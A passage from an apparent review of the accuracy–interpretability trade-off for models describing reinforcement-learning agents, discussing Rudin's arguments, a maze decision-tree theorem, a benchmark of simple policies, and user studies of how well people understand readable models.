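F(k) can't fall when the limit rises, because the old best model is still allowed. A model with at most three rules, for example, also has at most four. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) use the same argument for classifiers in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They treat interpretability as a restriction to a subset of the possible models, and the best model in the whole set is never worse than the best one in the subset. The argument works for any definition of "interpretable", which is useful because researchers don't agree on one.

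F(k) doesn't have to rise, though. For the maze robot it is flat from three rules onwards, so a reader who can follow three rules loses no faithfulness on this trip. More generally, *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where no accurate model is interpretable.

### The model that an algorithm finds

F(k) describes the best model that exists, and a learning algorithm may not find it. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a learned model into two parts:

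error = smallest error possible in the set + extra error from learning

A larger set of candidate models can only reduce the smallest possible error, but it often increases how far the learned model's error exceeds that minimum, because a flexible model also fits chance patterns in the data. Suppose the best tree with at most 10 leaves disagrees with an agent in 8% of states, and the best one with at most 1,000 leaves disagrees in 3%. With a few hundred examples, the learned small tree might be 2 percentage points worse than the best one, for an error of 10%, and the learned large tree 9 points worse, for an error of 12%.

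The search for a good tree can also fail. CART, the tree-building algorithm inside VIPER, adds one test at a time rather than searching for the best tree overall. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) warns that such algorithms may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. This may be why, in one of Ringer and Tokic's tasks, a pruned tree with 32 leaves scored higher than one with 126. The best tree with at most 126 leaves can't be worse than the best with 32, so either the pruning missed the best tree or the scores were noisy. In another task, where a car has to climb a hill, their trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

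Instead of fixing a size limit, Rudin looks for the model with the smallest value of

share of errors + λ × size

where λ is the increase in the error rate one would accept to make the model smaller by one rule. With λ = 0.01, the totals for the maze robot are 0.11 for one rule, 0.07 for two and 0.03 for three, so the three-rule model wins. With λ = 0.06 they are 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18, and the one-rule model wins, although it never reaches the goal.

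Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best list of if-then rules, took less than a minute on a dataset of criminal offenders, but only because its designers had found ways to rule out most of the possible lists. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a smaller model can be harder to find than a larger one, because learning a simple logical formula is sometimes intractable when learning a longer one is not.

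### Copying an agent and solving its task

Suppose a robot has to cross an open room of 11 × 11 cells to the top right-hand corner. In the 100 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column, moving right and moving up are equally good, and the robot's choice between them follows no pattern from cell to cell. A model that matches the robot everywhere may then need close to 100 separate entries. The policy "go right until you reach the wall, then go up" needs only two rules and is just as fast from every cell, but it agrees with the robot in only about 70 of the 120 cells outside the goal corner, or 58%.

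Describing an existing robot can take a more complex model than solving its task, because the description has to match the robot's behaviour, while a designer who only wants to solve the task can pick the simplest of many equally good policies. That is how SILVER's tree for RoadRunner could agree with its network in only 54.7% of states and still score slightly higher. The description can also be simpler than a solution. A maze robot that always goes forward can be described perfectly with one rule, although solving the maze takes three.

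Evidence that simple policies can solve a task doesn't show that a simple model can describe a given agent. Most of the debate about accuracy and interpretability concerns solving tasks.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past offences. She argues that simple rules often do about as well as neural networks on such data after proper preprocessing.

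One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate from more than 130 factors whether a person will be arrested again. CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and on data from Broward County in Florida the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. Since experts designed COMPAS by hand, matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best black box. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods are about as accurate as interpretable ones at this task.

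Her other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretability increased accuracy because readable models helped the team notice errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. A developer who can retrain an agent could benefit in the same way, but this doesn't help an observer who has to describe a finished agent.

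Rudin is more critical of copies. A copy that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong about it one time in ten, and the reader doesn't know when. She argues that a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. This is almost true by definition, because she counts a black box with a perfect readable copy as interpretable. But finding such a copy is still worthwhile, because a network with thousands of learned numbers might behave exactly like three rules, and nobody would know until someone had found the rules.

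A copy can match a black box's outputs but misrepresent how the black box produces them. If a black box predicts arrests from age and past offences, which are both correlated with race, a copy that uses race may match it closely. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the black box uses race.

Later surveys accept part of her argument. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models aren't automatically more accurate, but maintains that a trade-off exists in some situations. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes these as situations where the function to be learned is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough to support a complex model. Game-playing agents trained on millions of frames seem to fit this description better than court records.

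The measured gaps in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models are mostly modest. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues found that the best opaque models were less than 5% more accurate on average across 16 classification tasks from drug research. Bell and colleagues found no direct trade-off in public-policy tasks, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. These tasks consist of single decisions, however, whereas an agent's mistakes can add up over a run.

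Rudin suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all these decisions if the deployer had to prove that no such model exists. This would be hard to prove, because failing to find an interpretable model doesn't show that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids this difficulty by requiring organisations only to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

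### Mazes without a trade-off

The clearest result in Rudin's favour for agents is a theorem. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions. They prove that there is always an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree whose depth is at most proportional to

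log k + 2^d

For a flat maze, the proof extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole map and adds two lines through the goal, dividing the map into rectangles. From any starting point, some shortest route goes to a corner of the agent's rectangle and then from one crossing point to the next until it reaches the goal. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds this route. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the set of vertical and horizontal lines the agent could be between. It then compares the routes through the rectangle's corners, of which there are at most four.

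With 10 obstacles, there are up to 21 lines in each direction, which form up to 484 rectangles, and the tree needs about 10 tests to find the right one. With 1,000 obstacles, it needs only about 22 tests, but there are up to about 4 million rectangles. The construction gives each rectangle its own branch, so nobody could read the whole tree. Some of the tests also compare weighted sums of coordinates, which are harder to follow than a single threshold. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call the policy interpretable because it is a tree, without checking whether anyone can understand it.

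The theorem assumes a known map and fixed obstacles, so it doesn't cover a door that opens only with a key. It also depends on being free to choose among optimal policies. Mansour and colleagues illustrate this with two optimal policies for the same maze, one of which needs a much deeper tree than the other. If an agent already follows the more complicated one, the theorem doesn't provide a short description of it. Mansour and colleagues also acknowledge that for Go, chess and Atari games, nobody has found a readable policy that plays as well as the neural networks, and that it is unknown how much performance a readable policy would have to give up.

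### Fifteen kinds of policy in sixteen tasks

Kohler and colleagues looked for the price experimentally. They trained simple policies to imitate neural networks in eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. There were 15 kinds of policy:

- linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of the state's features
- decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees in the same five sizes, whose tests can combine several features
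- small neural networks in four sizes

This produced about 40,000 policies. To compare them fairly, the researchers rewrote each one as a plain Python program that carries out every operation in sequence. They used the time a computer takes to work out one action as a proxy for the effort of following the policy in one state, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, policies of the same kind had nearly the same measurements even when one was many times larger than another.

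Trees are simpler than networks when measured by computing time, because a tree skips most of its branches when it picks an action. Someone reading the whole program can't skip them, and a network can be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. Which model counts as simpler therefore depends on what the reader wants to do.

No single kind of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and score in every task. A small network was best in a simulated moon landing, and a tree was best in Pong. In the moon landing, policies could be simplified up to a point without scoring worse. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. That result reflects what imitation found with the available data, not a general failure of complex policies, since the original network is more complex and also solves the game. In Seaquest, a submarine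 game whose state has 180 numbers, none of the policies reached the required score. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how complex a good policy would be.

The benchmark measures how well simple policies score on tasks, not how closely they match the networks. It also had no human participants, though Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, for example that people find trees easier than equations. But a computer can test "feature 12" as quickly as "distance to the ball", while a person understands only the second. The method also doesn't suit programs with loops, such as ROTE's description of a patrolling robot, because the length of the rewritten program can change from step to step.

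### Are small models easier to use?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules hard to use. They wrote lists of rules about which meals or medicines suit different aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact changed.

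Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept about six. Naming a concept and defining it separately made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than spelling it out wherever it occurred. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. Questions about the effect of changing a fact took longer than simple predictions, and people generally made more mistakes on them. Checking an agent for safety involves many such questions.

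Neither length nor the number of concepts had a significant effect on accuracy, which may be partly due to how participants were selected. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. This probably removed the people most likely to make mistakes with complicated rules.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, that changed only how a model was presented and kept its predictions the same. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of the model, a simple formula that used either two features or eight. They saw either the formula or only its predictions.

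People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula, even though a model with eight numbers is very small. Seeing the two-feature formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had.

The most worrying result is that people who could see the model's formula corrected one of its errors less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. When the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. Seeing how a model works can therefore help people predict its output but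 make them less likely to notice its errors. The participants were lay people and the model made single predictions, so the effect may be different for engineers who monitor an agent.

### Are symbolic models easier to check?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined the common claim that formal specifications, which are logical rules for what an agent must do and when, are interpretable. They found 25 papers that made this claim or similar ones, but none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

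They then asked 62 people to judge whether rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid were valid, allowed a loss, or were impossible to obey. A rule was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win. A rule that only required the robot to reach the flag at some point and be at home at some point would be invalid, even though it sounds sufficient, because a robot could obey it by starting at home, walking to the flag and staying there.

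Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. They tended to accept rules as valid, and when a rule allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rule as a decision tree made no significant difference, so the notation wasn't the main problem. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

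The task was new to the participants and they had little practice, so trained staff might do better. Still, the rules had at most 49 symbols, far fewer than most real robots would need. People in the Zelda study successfully used written preconditions and effects, but they only had to find one sequence that worked. A safety check has to cover every case, and a program such as Z3, which checked the trees for Pong, is better suited to that. People would then only have to decide whether the program is checking the right property.

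More recent studies don't settle whether readable models help people predict agents. The SILVER study from 2025 didn't test whether people could predict the network's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues' study from 2026 had only eight participants. In August 2026, Ringer and Tokic were still calling for user studies to find out which measures of simplicity correspond to human understanding.

### Better concepts

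Suppose a robot turns left if an odd number of ten switches are on, and right otherwise. A decision tree that tests one switch at a time needs 1,024 leaves to describe this exactly, because the direction can't be determined until all ten switches have been tested. Even the best tree with 513 leaves is right only 75% of the time, because it is always right in half of the cases and no better than chance in the other half. A tree that can use the concept "an odd number of switches are on" as a test needs only two leaves.

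The complexity is now in the concept, which someone has to think of, a program has to detect, and the reader has to learn. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that learning a new concept takes longer than reading several extra lines. Their concepts were arbitrary, though, and a familiar one such as "the monster is alive" probably takes much less time to learn. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) treats the form and number of such concepts as open questions for experiments.

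A concept can also make a model short without making it informative. "The robot brakes when it detects danger" is a single rule, but is useless to a reader who doesn't know what the robot's software classes as danger. A fair measure of a model's size would include the definitions of any concepts the reader doesn't already know.

### A narrower scope

A model can also be short and accurate if it covers fewer situations. If eight of the ten switches never move in a particular building, a tree with four leaves describes the robot there perfectly. Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations are also short because each one covers a single failed action.

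The disadvantage of a narrow model is that the reader has to know where it stops being valid. If someone flips one of the eight fixed switches, the four-leaf tree's accuracy falls from 100% to zero, and nothing in the tree would show this. PCML's pessimistic conditions make the limits explicit by predicting success only in states that tests have confirmed, but this makes the conditions longer. A narrow model is also less suited to safety checks, because it may leave out the dangerous situations.

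### Several levels of detail

A large model may be manageable if people don't have to read all of it at once. Take a tree with 384 leaves, about the size of VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, and suppose it can be divided into 8 types of situation with 48 leaves each. A reader interested in one type then has to read the list of 8 types and the 48 leaves for that type, which is 56 entries. Rudin also notes that a large logical model can still give a short explanation of each decision.

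Nothing is lost as long as the details remain available, but checking the whole model still means reading all 384 leaves. Most readers will rely on the overview, which is a small model with the usual limits on its accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* calls this the approximation dilemma, in which an explanation must be simple enough for its audience but still include the model's essential features.

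Suppose the overview for one type of situation is "the paddle follows the ball". That may be right for 47 of the 48 leaves, while in the other the paddle moves away and misses. A reader has no reason to open the details unless the overview marks this exception. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment suggests that marking an unusual case can help people notice it, but someone first has to recognise which of the 384 leaves to mark.
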